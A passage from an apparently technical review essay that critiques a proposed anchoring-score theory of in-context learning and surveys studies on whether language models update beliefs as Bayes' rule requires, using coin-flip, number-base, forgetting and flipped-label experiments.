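| Examples needed to reach 90% | 0.64 | 2.31 | 3.84 |
| Width of the rise from 10% to 90%, in examples | 1.21 | 2.05 | 3.74 |
| Reported accuracy | 94.8% | 92.4% | 89.7% |

The half-way points come in the order that the theory predicts, and base 9 takes about ten times as many examples as base 10. This is the main quantitative evidence for UCCT. However, the densities and distances that Chang and colleagues report in the same version don't account for it:

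| | Base 10 | Base 8 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ρ_d | 12.69 | 9.67 | 9.62 |
| Distance d_r | 15.17 | 12.14 | 12.10 |
| ρ_d − d_r | −2.48 | −2.47 | −2.48 |
| Half-way point implied by the formula with + log k | 11.9 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Half-way point from the accuracy curves | 0.28 | 1.83 | 2.91 |
| ρ_d − d_r needed to match the accuracy curves | +1.27 | −0.60 | −1.07 |

The score before the log k term is nearly the same in all three bases, so it can't explain thresholds that differ tenfold. With the plus sign Chang and colleagues used in their fits, the formula puts the half-way point at about 12 examples for every base. With the minus sign, the half-way point would be at 0.08 examples, and accuracy would fall as more examples were added.

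The distances are between 12 and 15, but a distance defined as 1 minus a cosine can't exceed 2, so they either measure some other quantity or contain an error. Base 10 also has the largest distance, though it is the most familiar of the three bases and should have the smallest.

Chang and colleagues also say that the half-way point is proportional to d_r / ρ_d. That ratio is 1.20 for base 10 and 1.26 for the other two bases, so base 9 should need only 5% more examples than base 10. They credit base 10 with a tenfold advantage in density, but in their measurements it is only about 1.3 times as dense as base 9. If the critical value is d_r / ρ_d, a score of about −2.5 is well below it in every base, yet Phi-4 learned all three.

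The shape of the curves is a further problem. With + log k, the formula simplifies to

probability of success = k / (k + k₅₀)

where k₅₀ is the half-way point. Reaching 90% should therefore take nine times as many examples as reaching 50%, or about 26 examples in base 9. The reported figure is 3.84. The rise is much steeper than the formula allows, so the formula would need an extra constant for the slope even if the densities and distances were correct.

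Some of the tenfold difference may come from the curve fitting. The half-way point for base 10, at 0.28 of an example, lies between the accuracies at zero examples and at one, so its exact position depends on the curve drawn between them. The ratio of 2.91 to 0.28 is therefore less certain than the reported margin of ±0.05 suggests.

Adding in base 10 also gives some correct answers in the other bases. The sample problem in the August version, 54 + 13 in base 8, has the same answer as in base 10, 67, because neither column carries. If the digits are random, this is true of about 24% of two-digit problems in base 8 or base 9. Yet the reported 90% points and widths imply an accuracy of about 10% or less without examples. Either the curves fit poorly when there are no examples, or Phi-4 did worse than it would have by ignoring the tag and adding in base 10.

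The experiment still supports the simpler claim that Phi-4 needs more examples for a less familiar number base. A Bayesian account also predicts this, because a rare rule has a low prior. The November abstract again reports thresholds in the expected order and describes them as tracking density, distance and S, but it gives no new values for these quantities.

### Fine-tuning and the path through the layers

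Chang and colleagues rely on fine-tuning as evidence of hysteresis. They trained Phi-4 on one base at a time using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights. Training on base 8 or base 9 reduced accuracy in the other bases by 15.3 to 28.7%, whereas training on base 10 reduced it by only 2.1 to 4.6%. This shows that some tasks disturb others more than they are disturbed in return, but showing hysteresis would require taking the same task up through a threshold and back down. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the result provides little evidence about in-context learning.

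The theory's explanations of these results are too flexible, because without separate measurements of distance in the two cases, the theory can explain either an improvement or a decline. Training on worked steps as well as answers reduced interference between bases by about 40%, which Chang and colleagues attribute to a smaller distance. The same kind of training raised accuracy on two-digit problems by 8.3% but lowered it on four-digit problems by 12.7%, and they attribute the fall to a larger distance.

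They also measured density and distance across the layers of Phi-4, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B on 25 reasoning tasks. The density of the examples fell in the early layers, stayed low in the middle and rose again near the output. They interpret this as the model first encoding what is particular to each example, then working out the task, and finally putting the results into a common format. Distance in this study was the gap between the task's instruction and its examples, and it was larger for logic puzzles than for arithmetic or translation. Otherwise, density and distance changed quite differently across the layers of the three models. This fits poorly with the universality prediction, although that prediction concerns transition curves, not layers.

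If these paths could predict the number of examples a task needs, they would provide what the simple score lacks. The introduction to the August version reports that the depth of a turning point in the path predicted success on the tasks with an R² of 0.84, but the results section describes the findings as preliminary and doesn't show this calculation. According to the November abstract, two other features of the path, the peak anchoring strength and an area, predict the half-way point itself. This is the most promising claim in any version of the theory, but with only 25 tasks and many possible features to choose from, it needs a test on tasks that weren't used to select the features.

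### Redefining the minus sign

The August version's minus-sign prompt gives 2 − 3 = 5 and 7 − 4 = 11 as examples, followed by 15 − 8. GPT-4o, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek all treated the minus sign as addition and answered 23. Chang and colleagues attribute this to high density and low distance, but don't give a value for either.

In *The Missing Layer*, Chang adds a control that replaces the minus sign with ⊕, a symbol with no established meaning in school arithmetic. Given 7 ⊕ 4 = 11 and 5 ⊕ 2 = 7, models answer 11 to 8 ⊕ 3. They have to learn the rule but not override an existing meaning. Chang says this version is usually easier because there is less mismatch with what the model already knows. By the same reasoning, redefining the minus sign should involve a large distance, but the August version attributes the success of that redefinition to a small one.

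In another test, the examples were 33 − 27 = 60 and 11 − 9 = 20. These fit addition, but they also fit a rule that subtracts and multiplies by ten. On the question 57 − 81, which separates the candidate rules, the four models in the August version gave three different answers:

| Model | Answer | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 138 | Add the numbers |
| Claude 4 | 240 | Take the difference without its sign and multiply by ten |
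| GPT-4o | −240 | Subtract and multiply by ten |

Chang and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that the prompt is near the threshold, where small differences between models decide the outcome. Their account of GPT-4o shows that the score only loosely constrains the explanation. They describe addition as very dense and close to the examples, and GPT-4o's rule as moderately dense and further away, so according to the score GPT-4o should have used addition.

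Bayes' rule gives a simpler explanation. Both examples fit all three rules, so they provide no evidence for one over another, and a model's choice reflects only its prior. The sum and ten times the difference are equal only when the two numbers are in the ratio 11 to 9, as in 33 and 27. Adding any number of lines like 22 − 18 = 40 to the prompt would therefore change nothing. A single line such as 20 − 5 = 25 would show that the rule is addition, because the other two rules would give 150.

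The ICML version also reports how often models followed an altered rule at different prompt lengths. The last column shows the GPT-3.5 Turbo figures converted to log-odds.

| Examples | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Log-odds for GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 1 | 52% | 48% | 12% | −1.99 |
| 2 | 95% | 90% | 35% | −0.62 |
| 4 | 99% | 97% | 72% | +0.94 |
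| 8 | 100% | 100% | 88% | +1.99 |

The two stronger models reach the half-way point after about one example, while GPT-3.5 Turbo needs between two and three. Chang describes the rise as sharp, which is true of the stronger models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the log-odds rise fairly steadily, by an average of about 1.3 each time the number of examples doubles. This corresponds to a term of about +1.9 log k, whereas the log k term in the theory is negative.

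The steady rise per doubling also means later examples add less. The second example raises the log-odds by about 1.4, but each of the last four adds only about 0.26 on average. This fits the belief dynamics model, in which evidence accumulates more slowly as examples are added, better than a model that treats examples as independent and equally strong. Averaging over prompts could also produce this pattern.

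Chang reports a similar pattern when the examples redefine "and" as "or", redefine red as blue, or change the conversion from metres to feet. The number of examples needed varied by task, and stronger priors required more. This supports the idea that prior and context compete in several domains. The comparison is only qualitative, so it doesn't show that the curves have a common shape, which universality requires.

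Chang also found that answers were least stable under paraphrase during the transition, and compares this with the fluctuations of a physical system near a phase boundary. But any gradual change from one answer to another produces the most disagreement in the middle. If a model picks between two answers at random with equal probability, two of its replies will differ half the time. If the probabilities are 5% and 95%, they will differ less than 10% of the time. By this reasoning, answers should be as stable when the prior almost always determines them as when the examples do, yet Chang rates the prior's regime as unstable.

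### When the larger score wins

In *The Missing Layer*, the score becomes

S = ρ_d − d_r − γ log k

where γ sets the cost of each increase in the size of the prompt. Chang also replaces the measures of density and distance, which had already varied within the August version.

| Version | Density | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, general recipe | Closeness of the examples to one another | Angle between the default answer and the examples' pattern |
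| August 2025, number bases | Closeness of the examples to one another | Angle between the question and the average example |
| August 2025, layer study | Closeness of the examples, measured by angle | Angle between the instruction and the average example |
| *The Missing Layer* | Agreement among sampled answers, or the lead of the most probable answer | Average change in the answer when the prompt changes slightly |

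Researchers can estimate the new measures for models whose internal states they can't see. But the measures describe a model's answers, so the score no longer predicts behaviour from the geometry of the model's vectors.

Scores based on agreement among sampled answers can also be high for the wrong outcome. Suppose density is the share of sampled answers in the largest group that agree. With one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the altered rule 12% of the time. If all the other answers followed the ordinary rule, the density would be 0.88. With four examples, 72% of answers followed the altered rule, so the density would be 0.72. The score would have dropped even though the model followed the altered rule more often. A researcher can avoid this by scoring the two answers separately, but then each answer's density is just its share of the samples, and using density to predict the most common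 answer is circular.

Chang's procedure for fitting α and θ has a similar weakness. The researcher labels each run as anchored or not, using criteria that can include a small d_r, and then fits a curve that predicts the label from S. Since S also contains d_r, part of the relationship between S and the label is built into the procedure.

The ICML version replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison between rules. Each rule has a score, the rule with the higher score determines the answer, and the switch happens where the difference between the scores, ΔS, is zero. This makes more sense than a universal threshold, because how easily a rule wins should depend on its rival. The highest-scoring pattern already won in the appendix to the August version. Distance there was measured from each stored pattern to the pattern in the examples, so subtraction would get a low score because it fits "7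 − 4 = 11" poorly. Distance therefore plays a role like the likelihood in Bayes' rule. It was closer to a prior in the August version's main text, where it was measured from the model's default to the context's rule.

A comparison also raises a problem for the log k term. Both rules compete within the same prompt and therefore have the same k. If both scores include the cost γ log k, it cancels:

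ΔS = (difference in density) − (difference in distance)

The number of examples can then affect the outcome only by changing the densities or distances, and the theory has no formula for how it changes them. Chang and colleagues nearly make this point in the August version when they explain the ambiguous sums. They treat the log k term as constant, so density and distance determine the winner.

The most distinctive prediction in the ICML version is that too many examples make the model revert to its prior. Chang calls this over-baiting, after a metaphor in which the examples are bait and the model's patterns are fish. It can happen only if the penalty for adding examples lowers the score of the context's rule more than the prior's. Suppose that only the context's rule is penalized, by γ ln k for k examples, with γ = 0.5. If the rule's density minus its distance has levelled off at 1.5 and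 the prior's score is 0.3, the rule wins while 1.5 − 0.5 ln k is greater than 0.3, which is true up to 11 examples but not at 12.

It is hard to see why the penalty for prompt length should apply to only one of the two rules, since the examples take up the same space whichever rule wins. Chang gives two reasons for having a penalty at all. The first is that an efficient reasoner shouldn't need unlimited context, which is a good reason for a designer to prefer short prompts but doesn't affect a model's answer. The second is that long prompts may dilute the signal. Dilution could well cause mistakes, but not necessarily the ones the prior would produce.

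The table of accuracy by number of examples shows no reversal. All three models do best with eight examples, the longest prompt in the table. In Lin and Lee's experiment with altered addition, GPT-4 was still moving towards the altered rule between 8 and 16 examples. A reversal could still come with more examples, because γ can vary with the context. Halving γ in the example above postpones the reversal from the twelfth example to the 122nd. Unless researchers fix γ before the experiment, no prompt, however long, can refute the prediction.

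The table rules out some values of γ. If density is a share of answers and distance is an error rate, each lies between 0 and 1, and their difference can rise by at most 2. With γ equal to 1, as in the original formula, going from one example to eight subtracts 2.08 from the score. The score would therefore have to fall over a range in which GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 12% to 88%.

In its discussion of limitations, the ICML version calls UCCT descriptive, not predictive. This is a considerably weaker claim than in the August version, which presents S as a predictive metric, but it is reasonable because the constants in S have to come from the behaviour it describes.

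### Anchoring strength as a prior

The August version contains a proof that the transition is sharp, and it leads somewhere different from the rest of the theory. Chang and colleagues assume a finite set of patterns and n independent examples, with n equal to k. Each pattern's posterior probability is proportional to an exponential, and for long prompts its exponent is approximately

n × (average log-likelihood per example) + S / τ

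The first term grows with every example, while S enters only once. Subtracting the exponent for the prior's rule from the exponent for the context's rule gives the log-odds between them:

log-odds ≈ nD + (S_context − S_prior) / τ

Here D is the average evidence per example in favour of the context's rule. The formula is the basic odds formula with the difference in anchoring strength replacing the prior log-odds. If D is 0.8, τ is 1 and the context's rule starts 4 units behind, the two rules become equally probable at five examples, or at 2.5 if the context's rule starts only 2 units behind.

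No single value of S can therefore mark the boundary. In this case, the context's rule can overcome a deficit of up to 2.4 after three examples and up to 8 after ten. The critical value in the same appendix doesn't depend on n, so it can't account for this change. The proof also requires S to be positive, but the density and distance reported for the number bases give about −2.5 even before subtracting log k.

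Chang and colleagues also derive that the width of the transition should shrink in proportion to 1/√n. They say that doubling the evidence should roughly halve the width, but under this law the width would shrink by only about 29%. The number-base experiment can't test the law, because the width in the theorem is a range of S, while the width measured on Phi-4 is a range of prompt lengths.

If the proof's formula is right, a researcher would need both S and D to make a prediction, even with a perfect measurement of S. D is zero for the ambiguous sums.

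The proof also rules out over-baiting in long prompts. Suppose again that the penalty of log k applies only to the context's rule. The rule's log-odds then change by nD − (log n)/τ. Because n grows faster than log n, the evidence eventually exceeds the penalty for any positive D. With the values above, this happens from the second example onwards, and the rule's log-odds rise with every example after that.

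## Do models update as Bayes' rule requires?

The odds formula assumes that examples are independent given the rule. Researchers can check some consequences of this assumption without knowing a model's prior.

### What independent examples imply

Exchangeability means that the order of observations doesn't affect their probability, so for a coin, heads, heads, tails must be as probable as tails, heads, heads. This property nearly defines Bayesian inference for independent data. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, rely on de Finetti's theorem, which implies that any predictor that treats an endless sequence of flips as exchangeable makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with some prior over the coin's bias.

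The expected future prediction must also equal the present one. This is the martingale property. Suppose that a coin has landed heads twice in three flips and that every bias was equally probable at the start. The probability of heads on the next flip is then (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), or 3/5. If the next flip is heads, the probability for the flip after that rises to 4/6, and if it is tails, the probability falls to 3/6. The average, weighted by how probable each outcome is, stays where it was:

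3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5

If the average were different, someone could change the forecast just by imagining the next flip. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the other 50. If the model violates the martingale property, its average forecast for a patient can depend on whether it generates that patient's result first or last.

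Finally, uncertainty has to shrink at a known rate. The typical error in an estimate of a coin's bias is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of flips. For a fair coin, it is about 10 percentage points after 25 flips and 5 after 100.

A model can ignore the order of its context and still violate the martingale property, as *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out. For example, a predictor could give heads a probability of h² / (h² + t²) after h heads and t tails. It uses only the totals, so the order of the flips has no effect. After two heads and one tail, its forecast is 80%, but the average of its possible forecasts one flip later is 82%.

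### The martingale test

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though not every model on every task. They gave a model a series of observations, had it generate more, and checked whether the average drifted. They counted a result as a violation if it fell outside the range that a reference Bayesian model would produce 95% of the time.

| Data | Observations in the prompt | Observations generated | Result |
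|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Mostly consistent with Bayes' rule, except for GPT-4 |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Normally distributed numbers | 100 | 50 | Clear violations in every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | Violations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

In tests on coin flips, uncertainty shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule requires in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models was not Bayesian.

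The long runs of coin flips are the weakest part of Falck and colleagues' evidence. A model that follows Bayes' rule but has a 1% chance of departing from it at each step has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 flips, and a 63% chance in 100. They mostly use short runs for this reason. The failures on normally distributed numbers are harder to dismiss, because nearly every model showed a clear one.

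Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed up with newer models and ordinary multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They instructed the model to answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers still in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's average prediction drifted for about five answers and then settled. The drift shrank when they first added a few answers that the model had given independently, and shrank further when they fine-tuned the model to make its early predictions match its later ones. Both methods also reduced drift in OLMo-3-7B.

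A model's predictions can settle down without the model becoming Bayesian. For example, a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 60% has the martingale property but learns nothing. Settling also didn't improve Llama-3.1-8B's beliefs. On a test of common-sense questions, its accuracy was 78% when it answered directly but only 50% when Kim and colleagues used the answers from the repeated runs. Adding five independent answers to the prompt brought it back to 78%.

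### Bayesian on average

One reply to Falck and colleagues concedes that order matters and asks how much it costs. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measure a prediction's cost by its KL divergence from the Bayesian prediction. They then average the model's predictions over different orders of the same examples, and prove that

average cost of a single order = cost of the averaged prediction + cost of order sensitivity

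Suppose that the correct Bayesian probability is 60%, and that a model gives 50% when the examples come in one order and 70% in the other. The two predictions average to exactly 60%, so order sensitivity accounts for all of their excess log loss, which averages about 0.03 bits.

Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models, released in 2024, lists of random symbols. With 256 symbols in the prompt, and a small correction that keeps every probability above zero, predictions from a single order cost little:

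| | Two possible symbols | Four possible symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.020 bits | 0.039 bits |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.011 bits | 0.022 bits |

With so many symbols, however, simply using their frequencies gives almost the same answer as Bayes' rule. Shorter prompts are a better test, because raw frequencies give a probability of zero to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. After four examples with four possible symbols, the averaged prediction of Qwen2.5-7B was closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the raw frequencies by 0.76 bits. But adding one to each count before computing the frequencies did about as well as the Bayesian reference. This adjustment is itself Bayes' rule with a uniform prior, so the task can't distinguish Bayesian updating from adjusted counting.

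Qwen2.5-7B seems to use a count of how many times each symbol has appeared. Chlon and colleagues found that a small part of its activations encoded this count. Transplanting that part from one prompt into another restored 85 to 88% of the difference in the answer scores, while transplanting random parts had no such effect. Falck and colleagues' tests couldn't provide this evidence about mechanism.

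Order sensitivity comes largely from the signals that mark each token's position in the prompt. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbering at each example, the variance between orders fell by a factor of about 21. Order had no effect on the small transformers they trained without position signals, but the design of these networks guaranteed this.

"Bayesian in expectation" is a weaker claim than it sounds. Averaging over all orders of the examples removes the effect of order from any predictor, Bayesian or not, so the only evidence is how close the average is to the Bayesian prediction. Users also see the answer for one order, not the average. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the probability of the correct answer varied with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points when eight examples were reordered. A change that small rarely affects the answer unless two answers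 are nearly tied, as they are at the crossing point.

### Poor priors or faulty updates

The best-known evidence for Bayesian updating is a coin-flip study that Gupta and colleagues presented at ACL 2025, a language-processing conference. Coin flips make the correct answer easy to calculate. The researchers tested small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-2.

They first measured the prior with 50 differently worded prompts, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt hardly helped. Models without instruction tuning generally gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%, whatever the stated bias. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly for coins that always or never landed heads.

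Actual flips were more effective. Adding only three flips to the prompt brought Llama-3.1-8B's predictions much closer to the coin's true bias, and longer lists brought them closer still. Size made little difference among Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, though the largest was often the worst at using the flips. Gupta and colleagues concluded that most of the deviation from Bayes' rule came from poor priors rather than faulty updating.

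One of their results doesn't fit this conclusion. Even after 100 flips, Llama-3.1-8B's forecast didn't fully reach the coin's true bias. If its prior were strong enough to matter after 100 flips, the first three should hardly have moved the forecast. A prior equivalent to ten imaginary flips, seven of them heads, would give a forecast of 24.5% heads after 20 heads in 100 real flips, only 4.5 points above the observed frequency.

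Forgetting would explain both observations. Gupta and colleagues fitted a discount of 0.88 per flip to this model, which gives it an effective memory of about eight flips. Its forecast would therefore react quickly to the first few flips and then keep fluctuating with the latest ones. For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, the forecast would typically be off by about 10 percentage points no matter how long the prompt was, whereas an estimate from 100 equally weighted flips would typically be off by about 4.

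A newer study, *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), found errors that a single ordinary prior can't explain. It gave seven Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation. The coins landed heads 25, 50 or 75% of the time. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. A prior that favours heads could make predictions too high for one coin, but not also too low for another.

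Samanta and colleagues also found that the smaller models could give visibly different predictions when the same flips were put into a single prompt. The evidence about the coin is identical in either format, so part of the error must come from how a model processes the prompt.

### Evidence that fades with age

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, extended the idea of forgetting beyond coins. Before each new observation, their model of updating raises the old posterior to a power γ between 0 and 1:

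discounted belief ∝ (old posterior)^γ

This flattens the old belief, and Bayes' rule then applies to the new observation as usual. Earlier observations keep their full weight when γ is 1, and only the latest observation counts when γ is near 0.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, with and without instruction tuning, on 100 rolls of a loaded die and 100 normally distributed numbers. After 50 observations, the die began to favour a different face, and the average of the numbers changed from 2 to −2. The best-fitting γ was below 1 for every model on both tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that instruction tuning lowered γ, so that tuned models forgot faster. Gupta and colleagues found the same for Llama and Gemma, but Mistral-7B's γ rose from 0.69 to 0.91 with tuning.

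Zhang and colleagues also report that the gap between the language models and the discounted filter was typically less than 13% of the total error, and infer that the updating itself is sound. This comparison makes the models look better than they are, because the rest of the total is the gap between the filter and the true probabilities, which includes the error any learner makes before it has seen enough data.

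For a choice between two rules, the formula becomes

new log-odds = γ × old log-odds + r

where r is the evidence from the latest example. Forgetting can make a switch come sooner, because the prior fades along with the examples. Suppose again that the prior odds are 99 to 1 against the context's rule and that each example favours it by 3 to 1, which puts the switch at the fifth example without forgetting. With γ equal to 0.88, the log-odds run −4.60, −2.95, −1.49, −0.22, +0.91, so the switch comes at the fourth. Nobody has shown that the discounts measured on coins and dice also apply to rules, but if they do, a crossing point calculated from the simple formula will be too late.

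The martingale test can miss forgetting. In Gupta and colleagues' model of forgetting, the counts of heads and tails shrink by the same factor before each flip. This leaves the forecast unchanged, so the expected forecast after the next flip still equals the current one. Reordering the flips would reveal the forgetting, and so would measuring uncertainty, which stops shrinking once old flips fade as fast as new ones arrive. Falck and colleagues found that uncertainty declined slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, which fits this pattern, although other faults could also produce it.

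### Good and bad surprises

Updating can also depend on whether the news is good. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3, an early model from Anthropic, choose between pairs of slot machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing. The prompt listed the results of earlier plays. They described the choices with a standard model from psychology, in which the estimated value V of a machine moves part of the way towards each payout:

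new V = old V + α × (payout − old V)

The learning rate α was 0.87 when the payout was better than expected and 0.10 when it was worse. A win would raise an estimate of 25 cents to about 47 cents, while a loss would lower it only to 22.5 cents.

These rates violate the martingale property, since the estimate rises on average when wins and losses are equally probable. For machines that pay out 25 and 75% of the time, as in the experiment, the estimates would settle around 37 and 48 cents, although the true averages are 12.5 and 37.5. The better machine still has the higher estimate, so the choices can be good even when the estimates are wrong.

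The bias depended on how the prompt described the situation. When the prompt also included what the other machine would have paid, Claude learned more from bad news than from good news about that machine. When the prompt fixed the choice of machine, the bias disappeared. A Bayesian who knows how the machines work would learn the same from a payout no matter who chose the machine.

Two things weaken this as evidence against Bayesian updating. Schubert and colleagues inferred the learning rates from choices, and a habit of repeating the last choice could look like a reluctance to learn from losses. They also found the same asymmetries in networks they trained from scratch to play these games well, and such training should lead to Bayes-optimal play. If an optimal player can look biased under the psychological model, unequal learning rates alone don't prove that the updating is irrational.

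### Bayesian under some prior

Defenders of the Bayesian view can explain away many of these results by choosing a different prior, but if any prior is allowed, the view can't be refuted. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, and it predicts the next word by conditioning those probabilities on the words so far, which is Bayes' rule. Every language model is therefore Bayesian about its own texts, whatever it does with examples. Even failing a martingale test only means that the model gives different probabilities for the next flip and a later one, which is consistent if it doesn't treat the flips as alike.

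The claim becomes testable once someone specifies the hypotheses. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) notes that de Finetti's theorem applies to a transformer only if its predictions are exchangeable. It treats independent data as the simplest case of a wider class of Markov models, in which each item can depend on the items just before it. A language model that fails the order test may therefore still be Bayesian about such sequences.

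Forgetting has a similar defence. Someone who expects coins to change should give more weight to recent flips, and ordinary text often changes subject. The coins and dice in the forgetting experiments did change halfway, so forgetting was useful there. Feder and Urbanke's small transformers, which had trained only on sources that never changed, recovered slowly from a change, as this explanation predicts. But if the rule can change partway through a prompt, the simple odds formula no longer applies, because the crossing point depends on which examples came last as well as on how many there were.

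A suitable prior could explain even the overshooting in large models. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 90% after 75 heads in 100 flips. Bayes' rule gives the same forecast if the prior is that every coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. Researchers could test this explanation on other sequences, because the same prior implies a forecast of 89% whenever a fair coin has produced two more heads than tails.

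Falck and colleagues use a theorem to narrow the range of priors that could explain the violations they found. If the data are independent and the prior is reasonably spread out, the data eventually outweigh the prior, so Bayesians who start from different priors of this kind end up making nearly the same predictions. In one of their coin-flip tests, replacing a uniform prior with a very lopsided one changed the acceptable range by only about 0.0001. The violations therefore count against every reasonably spread-out prior over independent data, but not against a prior that expects the data to change or the two-coin prior, which gives a 75% coin zero probability.

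Some failures don't depend on the prior. In another task, Samanta and colleagues gave models a user's film ratings and asked which of four types the user belonged to and how the user would rate another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predicted ratings did not reliably improve. Telling a model to assume the type it had given the highest probability could improve its prediction. Under any prior, the predicted rating should already be an average over the types, weighted by their probabilities, so repeating the model's own answer back to it shouldn't have helped this much. The remaining defence of the Bayesian account is that the model's beliefs changed with the wording of the prompt, which differed for each question.

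### Networks with a known prior

Training a network on data from a known prior removes this freedom, because only one posterior is then correct. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, call such experiments "Bayesian wind tunnels". They compared a small transformer with the exact answer, as Wakayama and Suzuki did when measuring the Bayes gap. At each position, they calculated how far the entropy of the network's prediction (its uncertainty, measured in bits) was from the correct value.

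In one task, each sequence had its own hidden one-to-one mapping from 20 inputs to 20 outputs. A transformer with 2.7 million weights had an average error of 0.003 bits. The Bayesian answer only requires ruling out the outputs that have already appeared and treating the rest as equally probable, so the low error is less impressive than it sounds.

Their other main task was harder because the network had to track the hidden state of a random process from noisy observations, which requires a new calculation at every step. Its error was 0.000075 bits on sequences as long as those in training and 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long. That precision depended on the training, since another transformer of nearly the same size, which they used to compare network designs, had an error of 0.049 bits.

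Neither task required the network to decide what kind of rule it was facing, the decision that matters when a prompt contradicts the prior. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) added this step. Half of its sequences used an arbitrary code on 16 symbols, and the other half followed a simple rule, such as adding the same number to every input and wrapping around after 15. The first input-output pair fits both possibilities equally well. A second pair that fits the addition rule is 15 times as probable under that rule as under an arbitrary code, which raises the rule's probability to 94%. A third such pair raises it to 99.5%.

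They also tried a rule that swaps symbols in pairs, so that if 3 becomes 8, 8 becomes 3. For each rule, they trained transformers with 2.8 million weights, using either ordinary numbers or arbitrary symbols.

| Rule | Symbols | Average error in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | Numbers | 0.12 bits |
| Add a constant | Arbitrary, with the same meanings in every sequence | 0.009 bits |
| Add a constant | Arbitrary, with new meanings in every sequence | 1.28 bits |
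| Swap in pairs | Numbers | 0.011 bits |
| Swap in pairs | Arbitrary, with new meanings in every sequence | 0.009 bits |

With numbers, the network's uncertainty jumped as soon as a single pair broke the addition rule, which is what Bayes' rule requires when a hypothesis becomes impossible.

The failure with changing meanings is the strongest evidence here against the idea that training on prediction automatically produces Bayesian inference. Each of those sequences began with a key that gave the order of the symbols, so an exact Bayesian would have predicted them as well as it predicted numbers. A network with 316 million weights still had an error of 1.17 bits. Another network learned to read the key perfectly, but one that had to read the key and then add a constant got only 18.6% of answers right, compared with about 6% for guessing. A different prior cannot explain this result, because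 Dalal and colleagues chose the prior and generated the data from it.

Dalal and colleagues also gave general-purpose language models the same kinds of task. The models' predictions moved in the right direction, but their error was about 55 times that of the small specialised transformer. This figure is rough because the researchers could see only the five most probable answers or a small number of samples. Even so, the gap is so large that the near-perfect scores of specially trained networks are a poor guide to how precisely a language model updates.

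## Can examples always override the prior?

In the odds formula, enough examples can outweigh any prior above zero, unless their combined evidence levels off before it outweighs the prior. Whether the evidence levels off this early in language models matters to anyone who relies on a prompt to change a model's behaviour.

A low score at the end of a prompt isn't enough to tell whether more examples would override the prior. Suppose a model follows a new rule 10% of the time after 8 examples and 30% after 16. The log-odds of following the rule have risen from −2.2 to −0.8, so a longer prompt may be enough. If the model follows the rule 30% of the time after both 100 and 200 examples, further examples have probably stopped adding evidence.

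Researchers also disagree about what counts as overriding a prior. Some require only that the new rule become more probable than the old one, while others require the model to become as confident in the new rule as it would have been in the old one.

### Random labels and flipped labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues gave language models examples with randomly chosen labels and found that accuracy dropped only slightly. They concluded that models learn the format and the set of possible labels from the examples, but not how inputs relate to labels. We can infer little from this about whether examples can override a prior. If half the labels in a sentiment task are right by chance, the examples support the ordinary rule about as often as the flipped one. The log-odds between the two rules then barely change, so a Bayesian with a strong prior would ignore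 the labels too.

Flipped labels are a better test because every example supports the same new rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) used 16 examples per label. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would score 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with ordinary labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, fell only to about the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges as models get larger. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, found the same trend in several model families, with and without instruction tuning.

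Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed both findings. They tested Llama and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion weights, using every number of examples that would fit in the prompt, and recorded probabilities as well as answers. Random labels made predictions worse in nearly every case where the model could do the task. They pointed out that Min and colleagues used only 16 examples, measured only accuracy and tested just one model with more than 20 billion weights.

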